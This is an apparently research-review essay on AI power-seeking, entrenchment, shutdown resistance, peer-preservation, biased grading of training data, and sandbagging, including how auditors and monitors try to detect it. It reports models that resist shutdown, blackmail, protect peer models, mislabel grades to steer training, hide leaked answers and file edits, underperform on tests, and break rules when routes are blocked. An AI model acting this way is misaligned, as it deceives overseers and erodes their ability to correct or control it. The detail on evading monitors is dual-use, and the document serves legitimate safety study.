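Two bookkeepers might each keep a firm's accounts in a system that nobody else understands. One does it because she finds the system convenient, while the other started after hearing that the firm might outsource her job. They are equally hard to replace, and the firm willingly gave them all the access they have, but only the second set out to become hard to replace. A test for power-seeking that checks only for unauthorised access would miss her, while one that counts everyone who is hard to replace would wrongly flag the first bookkeeper too.

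The definition of power-seeking should therefore include power that people grant an agent, if the agent helped bring about the grant by doing something its task didn't require. Researchers could in principle test for this by letting an agent choose between two equally good solutions, one that any engineer could take over and one that depends on the agent itself. They would vary only whether the agent has read about plans to replace it. If reading about the plans made it choose the solution that depends on it more often, that would be evidence that it aims to make itself hard to remove. If the rate stayed the same, habit would be the better explanation, even if the rate was high.

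### Threatening a model with replacement

Researchers have mostly tested what models do when they are about to be replaced. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested models from across the industry in fictional scenarios. In some, models would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown, according to a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenarios as giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, which may include preventing its own shutdown. Across three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

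Kutasov and colleagues, who work on Anthropic's models, think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In their view, when the model had tools in a tense situation, it fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about AI, and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In one scenario, it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. This explanation doesn't involve a wish to survive, but an agent with access to real email could still do real harm.

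How much a low score meant depended on the training that produced it. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar temptations cut the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well, and the model trained on it also behaved better in a broader assessment.

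Among newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail. But Anthropic had trained it on scenarios built like the test, and in situations unlike them it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic also trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios but did not publish full results for it. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted the company's explanation that the model had often said it was in a test, and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies.

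Google DeepMind's findings suggest that the original rates depended heavily on wording. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the company's researchers found scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once they removed instructions stressing the importance of the goal. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) later planted opportunities to scheme in coding tasks within Google's own research software, as described in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. Gemini models did not take these opportunities unprompted, but sometimes did when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal.

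#### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Potter and colleagues published in March 2026, avoided instructions of that kind. In the set-up Kahn describes, one model had to grade a second model or manage the server that held the second model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Company files revealed that doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown, but nobody told the first model to care about that.

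All seven models that Kahn lists took some steps to protect the other model, by inflating its marks, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the files described a good working relationship. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argue that the other model deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when a peer was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without.

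An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models. It confirmed that they protect trusted peers more than distrusted ones, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with their set-up unchanged, their new figures also differed from the original ones. The 99.7% figure is therefore best read as a result for one version of Gemini 3 Flash in one month.

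The replication also swapped the AI peer for a human employee who would be fired after a poor mark. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI had. This looks more like misplaced leniency towards a colleague than the most alarming possibility, that AI systems side with one another against people. Confusion is a poor explanation for at least one model. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it wrote in its reasoning that the act conflicted with its instructions and justified it anyway.

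Lenient grading can still entrench AI systems, even if neither the grader nor the model being graded seeks anything for itself. If a company uses one model to decide whether another is good enough to keep, an inflated score can leave the weaker model in place.

#### Why resisting shutdown is the narrower test

Blackmail, disabled switches, and the refusals of valid stop orders in SysAdmin all occur after someone has decided to remove a system. The same is true of the contested experiments in which models interfere with a shutdown script. Researchers can count these cases because each is a single event that breaks a rule.

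An AI system becomes indispensable over months of permitted work, after which nobody decides to remove it. An agent could obey every stop order and still be impossible to do without. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back five days after withdrawing it, although the model had done nothing to resist. Conversely, a model may resist shutdown in every trial even though its owner could replace it by changing a line in a settings file. Evaluators therefore learn little from good shutdown test results about how much operations depend on a system or how attached people are to it.

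### Shaping the next model

Developers increasingly use models to grade other models' answers, and use those grades to help train later models. A grader whose goals conflict with the direction of training could alter its grades. Lynch and colleagues tested for this with a design that isolates the motive unusually well.

One test used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, either to help distress AI subjects in an experiment or to help run a surveillance system. The grader had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant, and the correct answer was always non-compliant. In one version of the prompt, a non-compliant label would be used to train future models not to make such refusals. In the reversed version, the training would discourage compliance.

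Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the correct one would discourage refusals, and in 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence must account for most of the difference. A stricter definition of compliance cut the errors sharply, partly because several models then declined to give a label. Under the original definition, the Claude models mostly declined when given a formal option to do so, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

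Models from other developers mislabelled far less often, between 1.1% and 14.4% of the time in the harshest condition. The comparison is unfair to Claude, though, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to endorse and did not search as hard for what other models might defend.

In 11 of 20 trials of another simulation, set in an AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training run it objected to. Only one other model did this secretly, in a single trial, though many intervened openly. In 12 of its trials, Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, which makes the result harder to apply to real work.

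The grading result is the best evidence so far that a model will try to influence its successors. The models needed no extra access, because their job was to grade transcripts. They used the authority people had given them, but for a purpose nobody had approved. They were protecting a kind of behaviour, often a decent one. But a developer that trains on such grades would find it harder to correct that behaviour in the next model, whether it was good or bad.

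### Entrenchment that nobody intends

According to the *gradual disempowerment* argument, people might end up with little influence even if no AI system conspires to take it. On this view, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not function without people's work and consent. That need weakens as AI becomes the cheaper and better option in more roles. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to citizens whose wages it no longer taxes. Firms and governments that hold back lose ground to those that don't, so even people who see the danger keep delegating to AI.

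*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models one part of this process, adapting an older equation for how technologies become locked in. The benefit to each user of relying on AI is

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

where *n*ₐ is the number of people who rely on it, *P*ₐ is the quality of the results, *C*ₐ is the effort of getting them, and *r* is the advantage each user gains from every other user. Quality rises at first. Past some level of use it falls, because errors spread while people lose the skill to notice them. But each user's benefit goes on rising as long as *r* is larger than the quality lost with each additional user, divided by *C*ₐ. People can thus have good reasons to keep relying on a system that is getting worse.

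Critics of the larger argument answer that losing relative power need not make anyone worse off. Retired people, for example, can live comfortably on what they own without working, because the law protects them. But this reply relies on the law, which the larger argument counts among the institutions that are coming to depend less on people.

If an AI system can become entrenched without intending to, its entrenchment does not seem to be a sign of power-seeking. An agent can be hard to replace whatever its aims, and treating this as a precursor to power-seeking would produce false alarms at every company that uses AI heavily. Entrenchment still matters to the risk because it affects *p*, the chance in Carlsmith's inequality that an attempt to gain power would succeed. A misaligned system that already runs a company's research has less left to seize, so a weaker disposition to seek power would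 be enough to make it try.

AI companies are now handing that sort of authority to their AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed and divides the work into execution, review and decision-making. Companies have handed over execution the most, and Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software. In review, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Companies have handed over decision-making the least, and people still set the main directions and approve large training runs and releases. Agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but "led" means they carried out most of a task while people supervised and approved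 the result.

The pressure to continue resembles the gradual disempowerment argument, applied to a single firm. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person. Each step that people keep now causes a delay, and a competitor may be willing to drop that step. Pistillo and colleagues fear a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent that helps with training and testing passes its faults to a more capable successor. The grading experiment suggests that part of this cycle is plausible, though it used prepared transcripts and the graders defended behaviour that many people would approve of.

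Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate, such as shutting down agents. They also want companies to plant flawed proposals among those that agents submit and measure how often people reject them. Both would be useful checks on whether people still exercise the authority they formally have. But neither measures how hard it would be to replace the agents, so a company could pass both and still be unable to continue its research without them.

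## Hiding capabilities

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. Much of what people know about a model comes from tests, and if it does badly on a test of a dangerous skill, its developer will normally conclude that it lacks the skill. A model that sandbags such a test would mislead its developer without taking any extra access or disobeying an order to stop. People would still have the final say over whether to release the model, but they could decide wrongly because of the false result.

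### What a low score can mean

If a model scores 35% on a test of hacking skill, the most likely explanation is that it isn't very good at hacking. It may also have refused many questions because they looked harmful, but a tester can see and count refusals. Or the tester may have set up the test badly, with vague instructions or a missing tool. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability *elicitation*, and poor elicitation can make an able and willing model look weak. The model is sandbagging only if it could have done better under the same conditions and presented worse work as its best.

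It is hard to say whether a model is underperforming deliberately. In practice, researchers check whether its score changes when the questions are equally difficult but something else differs, such as what the model has read about the consequences of doing well.

Developers sometimes make their own models underperform. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's usefulness for building advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card passage that disclosed this. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research group Forethought, calls it "deliberately triggered sandbagging", because a separate program detected requests for such work and silently made the answers worse. Anthropic chose to hide the ability, so the episode is not evidence about the model's own tendencies. But an outside tester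 who had not read the system card could have concluded that the model lacked the ability or was sandbagging on its own.

### Why sandbagging undermines other tests

Successful sandbagging is harder to notice than the other two signs. An agent that takes extra access leaves a permission in a file, and an entrenched system becomes obvious when somebody tries to replace it, but sandbagging leaves only an ordinary low score. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that the people who decide on releases read such a score as evidence that the capability is absent.

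Unlike most safety tests, tests of dangerous skills also give a misaligned model an incentive to behave badly. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that in other tests such a model avoids getting caught by choosing the good action, whereas in a test of dangerous skills it avoids unwelcome consequences by choosing to underperform.

Hiding capabilities can also undermine tests of other behaviours. If a model conceals how well it can break out of a sealed environment, for example, researchers may test its power-seeking in one it can escape.

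### A safeguard that never switches on

Suppose a developer lets only vetted customers use any model that scores at least 50% on a hacking test (the numbers here are invented). The test has 200 tasks. A new model can solve 120 of them, or 60%, but it deliberately solves only 70 and scores 35%. That is 15 points below the threshold, so nobody has a reason to treat it as a close call, and the developer releases the model to everyone without the restriction.

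The shortfall can be written as

$$s = c - r - u - b$$

where *s* is the score the tester sees, *c* is the score the model is capable of, *r* is the loss from refusals, *u* is the loss from poor elicitation, and *b* is the loss from sandbagging. The tester knows only *s* at first. The transcripts show no refusals, so *r* is zero. Clearer instructions and better tools raise the score to 38%, which accounts for three points of *u*. The tester then trains the model briefly on a few correctly solved tasks, and the score jumps to 60%. The safeguard now applies.

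The jump doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. The training may have taught it something new, or fixed a misunderstanding that no instruction had cleared up. If the same training lifted an honest model from 38% to 48%, such effects would explain perhaps ten of the 22 points, and the rest would be suspicious but not conclusive. The developer deciding on release should apply the safeguard whatever the cause, because the model can reach 60% after a little training, but the cause still matters a great deal for working out whether the model is hiding things.

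A real test produced a similar gap for an innocent reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, in which the warning threshold was the expert baseline of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of them wrong. These scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. If the model had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are recognisable, but it couldn't do the same for deliberate mistakes, which look like any others.

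### From obedient to unrequested underperformance

Researchers first checked whether models could underperform selectively. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) told models to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper that compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, reports that a model gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered under other instructions. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), models could do this on dangerous topics while their general performance held up, which would make the drop harder to notice. Because the models were following instructions, the experiment showed that they can underperform selectively, not that they tend to do so without being told.

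In Apollo Research's 2024 mathematics test, nobody told the models to do badly. *Lessons from a Chimp* reports that a model scored lower when it knew a high score would count against it than when it didn't know this, and that it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The comparison makes confusion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how often a model would do the same with a weaker goal or no goal.

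In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, from 2025, GPT-5 again sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it pursue a long-term goal. It was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and the goals in its instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was. Instrumental convergence predicts that a model will protect abilities that serve its goal. But the researchers supplied the goal here, and most users never give a model such a single-minded goal.

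By July 2026, OpenAI was treating sandbagging as its own research category in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, with tests run by Apollo Research. In one test, according to the news site Forkast, the model tried to game the evaluation but was entirely wrong about the evaluation's purpose in roughly 70% of samples, so its strategies did not work. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo reports no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The failed attempts are still little reassurance, since they failed because the model guessed badly.

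### A contest between hiders and auditors

None of these experiments measured how well an auditor could spot sandbagging without knowing in advance where it was. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a contest to measure this (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. The team trained two of them, the sandbaggers, to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the sandbaggers still had the ability, and each had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits. One sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning.

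A blue team of similar size then had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

| | First phase, without training | Second phase, with training |
|---|---|---|
| **Sandbaggers caught** | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
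| **Honest models wrongly suspected** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Models classified correctly** | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would, on average, have done better than the blue team. After the first phase, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. In the second phase, it caught Cedar but persuaded itself that its correct suspicion of Oak, the other sandbagger, was wrong.

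The blue team put the chance that a model called Yew was sandbagging at 95%, but Yew was honest. It was a copy of a small model that the team had as a trusted reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of that apparent size to be more capable, so it found ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed.

The contest was deliberately hard. In a trial round with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. The rules may also have inflated the team's confidence, because to win it had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging. Ten models over both rounds and a single blue team are too few to estimate a general detection rate. But the results show that a competent team with full access to a model can fail badly, and that false alarms are as much of a problem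 as missed cases.

### How testers look for it

The blue team's best method, the one in the invented example, was to train a model on a single correct solution and check whether its score rose. This exposed Cedar, and later analysis found that it restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises where Oak was holding back. The training would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so a large rise can exaggerate how much a model was hiding. An honest model also gained ten points from the training on a set of hard science questions.

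Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging because it removed sandbagging more reliably than it detected it. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. The training also requires a correct solution, which nobody may have for the hardest tasks. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), researchers trained models that could resist another form of elicitation, based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

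Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, using a simple classifier called a *probe*. In the contest, probes pointed to Cedar across many tests and would have improved the blue team's verdicts, but they also reacted to harmless habits of speech, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another. Researchers have also added random noise to a model's internal activity. Noise should make an honest model perform worse, so an improvement suggests that something was suppressing the model's ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the contest and got ambiguous results.

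*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests language models with a method that clinical psychologists use to assess patients who may be faking an impairment. The method needs no access to the model's internals. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random will average 25 correct answers and has only about a 1% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform mostly favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answer. The test also can't detect underperformance from a score like the 35% in the invented example, because that score is above chance.

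Reading a model's written reasoning used to look more promising, because the model in Apollo's mathematics test had written down its plan. OpenAI has since found that this method may not keep working. It told GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning still caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, and it did not hide what it was doing on this test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, so the result shows what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. Still, if a monitor finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning, that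 is weak evidence that the model was trying its best.

*Propensities Please* describes a design that avoids having to know a model's true ability. Researchers give a model the same questions with and without a note about the consequences of scoring well. In the version with the note, the model reads that it has already answered ten questions correctly and that any model with more than ten will have its capacity for sabotage removed. The measure is then

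$$G = s_{\text{without note}} - s_{\text{with note}}$$

and because ability is the same in both conditions, it cancels out. The model has to believe the note, though, and the researchers train it on invented documents that support the claim. They also give it a goal and tell it to underperform covertly on such tests, so their experiment checks whether the method can expose a model that they already know to be a sandbagger. Models increasingly recognise tests, and in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 such awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

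*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* criticises the usual way of testing these detectors, which is to build one sandbagging model and see whether the detector can tell it from an honest one. This doesn't show how well the detector would work against an opponent who adapts. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its account of how models suppress an ability could help auditors recover that ability, but could also help someone train a model to resist their efforts.

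### What Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Mythos Preview. It had run the biological tests on a version of the model without the usual training to decline harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Another Claude model graded every transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort, and a researcher read the twenty it marked as suspicious.

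Most of these cases had explanations other than sandbagging. In four, the model found a way to cheat, decided against it on ethical grounds and submitted a worse answer. A crude detector would have counted this honesty as sandbagging. In five others, the model submitted a working answer and only then said it refused to take part.

In one transcript that came closer to sandbagging, a model that had to train a predictor used administrator rights to find the correct answers and the scoring code. With these, it built several unfairly accurate predictors. It reasoned that one with almost no error "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and eventually submitted a less accurate one that still passed easily. Anthropic does not consider this a central case of sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating, not to appear less capable. The model had also found a code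 comment describing this exploit as an interesting capability to observe, and it took the comment as a possible excuse.

Finding only one doubtful case in 1,000 transcripts suggests that sandbagging that leaves traces in the text is rare. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate failures that look like honest ones, which the blue team could not find in Cedar's transcripts either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

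#### Hidden ability or hidden misconduct

Anthropic found clearer cases of concealment when its staff used earlier versions of Mythos Preview. In one session, the model was told not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. It accidentally ran too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. Without disclosing this, the model submitted the leaked figure but widened the margin of error around it, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". In another session, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. It left a comment saying this would keep later comparisons of the files clean. That is a conceivable reason, but patterns in its internal activity that Anthropic associates with concealment and manipulation were active at the time.

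Anthropic estimates that such cases made up less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. It saw no clear case in the final version, but cautions that the rate could be higher in settings where there is more to cover up. The doubtful transcript from the capability tests did come from the final version, however. The model there also made its work look worse to avoid suspicion, so the reasoning behind the clear cover-ups was still present in the final version.

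These are cases of hidden misconduct more than hidden ability. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, whereas the model with the leaked answer looked more capable because it had not worked out the figure itself. The wider margin made the leaked answer more believable. The file edits are harder to classify. The model used its full ability and hid what it had done, but anyone who missed the edits would also not have learned that it could get around the permissions.

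To cover up a breach or to sandbag, a model has to anticipate how its work will look to someone checking it, and early versions of Mythos Preview could evidently do that. A monitor has two chances to notice a cover-up, because it can spot either the breach or the attempt to hide it. If a model sandbags without having broken a rule first, the monitor can only notice a wrong answer.

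## Telling a motive from a mistake

An administrator who finds the extra line in the auditor example knows what the agent did, but not whether it wanted lasting control of the server or made a mistake. The file looks the same either way, so studying it more closely won't help. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent would have done if one feature of the job had been different.

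| Explanation | Feature to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Wish for control** | Make the limit clear and the permitted route easy | The agent still takes the rights, and does so more often if it has read that it will lose access |
| **Misread instruction** | State the limit unmistakably | It stops |
| **Role-play** | Remove details that make the job look like a story or a puzzle | It stops, or does it less |
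| **Blocked path** | Provide a permitted way to finish, or to report being stuck | It stops |
| **Hallucinated task** | Hide the names of later jobs, which misled Gemini 2.5 Pro in SysAdmin | It stops |
| **Habit** | Make the extra rights useless | It takes them anyway |

More than one explanation can be true of the same act. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. By that definition, an agent that knowingly breaks a rule because it can't finish the user's job any other way is misaligned, even if finishing the job is all it wants. Evidence that an agent acted knowingly is therefore not by itself evidence that it wanted control.

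### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment in which models appeared to resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the design. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the model saw a notice that the next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. If the model still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

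The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that the order applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67%. It fell to 2% only when they said the order outranked "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, offered a more ordinary explanation, that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model to solve all the problems but had also announced a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. To comply, the model had to trigger its own shutdown by asking for the next problem as soon as it saw the shutdown notice.

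Gemini complied in 7% of runs. This rose to 84% when the user's first message warned that a shutdown might come and told Gemini to allow it. It rose to 100% when the message also said that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths and that the model should keep asking for problems. The 7% is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted every other response as a failure, including handing in the answers early or saving them to a file, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. But some of the failures in the second version, which made up 16% of runs, were more serious, such as renaming the shutdown script or removing permission to run it.

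Two further versions provide direct evidence about a survival motive. In one, the message said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and Gemini still complied every time. In the other, the researchers returned to the original, vaguer instructions but sent the shutdown order after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini again complied every time. The second result is more useful because a model that wished to survive might still obey a clearer order, but here the order was no clearer than before and only the conflict with the task had been removed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in both versions, over 500 runs each.

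So, at least in this test, these three models did not resist out of a desire to go on existing. Their resistance may still not have been a simple misunderstanding. A commenter on the post argued that a model might well see that staying on would help with its task, and give way only because it cares more about explicit instructions. Such a model would also comply 100% of the time once the instructions were clearer. One author replied that this is instrumental reasoning limited to the task in hand, and is little evidence of whether training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter saw no real difference, since an agent that reasons this way about one task can do so about any other.

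Palisade's researchers agree that the resistance came largely from a push to finish the task, and say they never claimed a survival drive. They add that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the finding is reassuring. It is not especially reassuring under the theory of instrumental convergence, which never depended on a wish to survive. The chess robot in Omohundro's lecture also resists being switched off only because it could not play chess otherwise.

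Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from Palisade's results: nothing harmful was at stake, it was one study of one task, the stubborn resistance came mostly from Grok 4, and clearer wording removed the behaviour in Google DeepMind's version. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4 and because people using agents at work are unlikely to write that an order to stop outranks everything else. Google DeepMind concluded that the results point more to a risk of accidents from unclear instructions than to models pursuing an agenda.

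### When the permitted route is blocked

The Instrumental Choices benchmark was partly a response to this dispute. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues wanted jobs with a clear official procedure, so that a model that took the shortcut could not easily have misread the request. Besides the budget and computing-account jobs described earlier, the agents had five others, in which the shortcuts were to draw on a restricted reserve to pass an audit, override a maintenance stop to finish a software rollout, disable the cost controls that were about to end a training run, tamper with the scheduled shutdown of the agent's own machine, and leave hidden notes for future sessions.

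Each job came in eight versions. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route was open. The other versions changed the baseline by telling the agent that someone was watching, making the rule vague, calling the task critical, calling it critical and adding talk of existential stakes, permitting the shortcut, permitting it but making it useless, or blocking the official route while still forbidding the shortcut. Each of the ten models did every version of every job three times, so each version had 210 runs. Overall, agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of runs. Software measured this by checking the state of the machine after each run, so the figure depends very little on anyone's interpretation of what the model wrote.

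| Change | Compared with | Effect on use of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Block the official route | Baseline | +15.7 points (33 more runs) |
| Permit the shortcut | Baseline | +6.2 points (13 more runs) |
| Make the rule vague | Baseline | +4.8 points (10 more runs) |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | Permitted and useful | −7.6 points (16 fewer runs) |
| Call the task critical, with or without existential stakes | Baseline | No comparable rise |

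The run counts follow from the published percentages. The percentages also imply that between 36 and 39 of the 86 cases came from the version with the blocked route, and that at least 16 came from runs where the rules allowed the shortcut.

The results fit an agent that follows the procedure while it works and looks for another way when it doesn't. In versions with an open route, the models finished 98.9% of the jobs. Other explanations fit less well. If the models had used the shortcut out of habit, they would have kept using it after it became useless. If they had been acting out a drama, existential stakes should have made them use it more. Misreading the rule may explain some cases, since the vague rule did raise the rate, but it can't explain the largest effect, which came from blocking the official route and leaving the rule as clear as it was in the baseline.

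Most models still didn't cheat when the route was blocked, and they completed only 12% of the blocked jobs. In the budget job, GPT-5.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 both began by cutting services to safe levels, and both ended 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. It did not hide the transfer, so this is a poor example of scheming, but its message plainly took into account finance's authority over the transfer.

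The two Gemini models behind most of the cases took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their combined runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Anyone who argues that any capable agent tends to take useful shortcuts has to explain why these two, which are among the most capable models, didn't.

#### A reminder or a way to report being stuck

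Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran a follow-up on the two Gemini models, using only the blocked versions of the three jobs with the most cases. With no remedy in place, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers tried three remedies separately: a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy, a specific statement of the limit in the prompt, and a tool for recording that the job was stuck, which counted as finishing it. Each reduced this to 4 of 18 runs.

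With 18 runs per condition, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the remedies take little effort, and their success is evidence that the model did not strongly want extra resources. The tool's one advantage over the reminders was that 14 of its 18 runs ended in an accepted report, whereas runs with the reminders mostly ended in an honest failure.

The remaining cases are harder to excuse as mistakes. One Gemini 3.1 Pro run made the forbidden transfer, reversed it to respect the ban, then reclassified the other team's budget as an internal resource and made the transfer again. In another run, the model reported that it was stuck only after it had overridden the maintenance stop and finished the rollout. These models had understood the rule but seem to have given it less weight than the job.

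*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a similar case. When a tool it had to use failed to return a number, Gemini 3 seriously violated its instructions in 16 of 20 runs, and the post argues, based on the model's written reasoning, that it did so knowingly. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the violations disappeared once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. Both findings can be right, because a model may knowingly break a rule only because nobody has told it what else would be acceptable.

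### Prompts that invite the behaviour

In March 2026, Mia Hopman and colleagues reported on tests of agents in realistic scenarios where they could preserve themselves, gather resources or protect their goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' summary, scheming was rare under realistic conditions but very sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged the model to act as an agent with goals. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's research software, though their study shares an author, David Lindner, with Hopman's.

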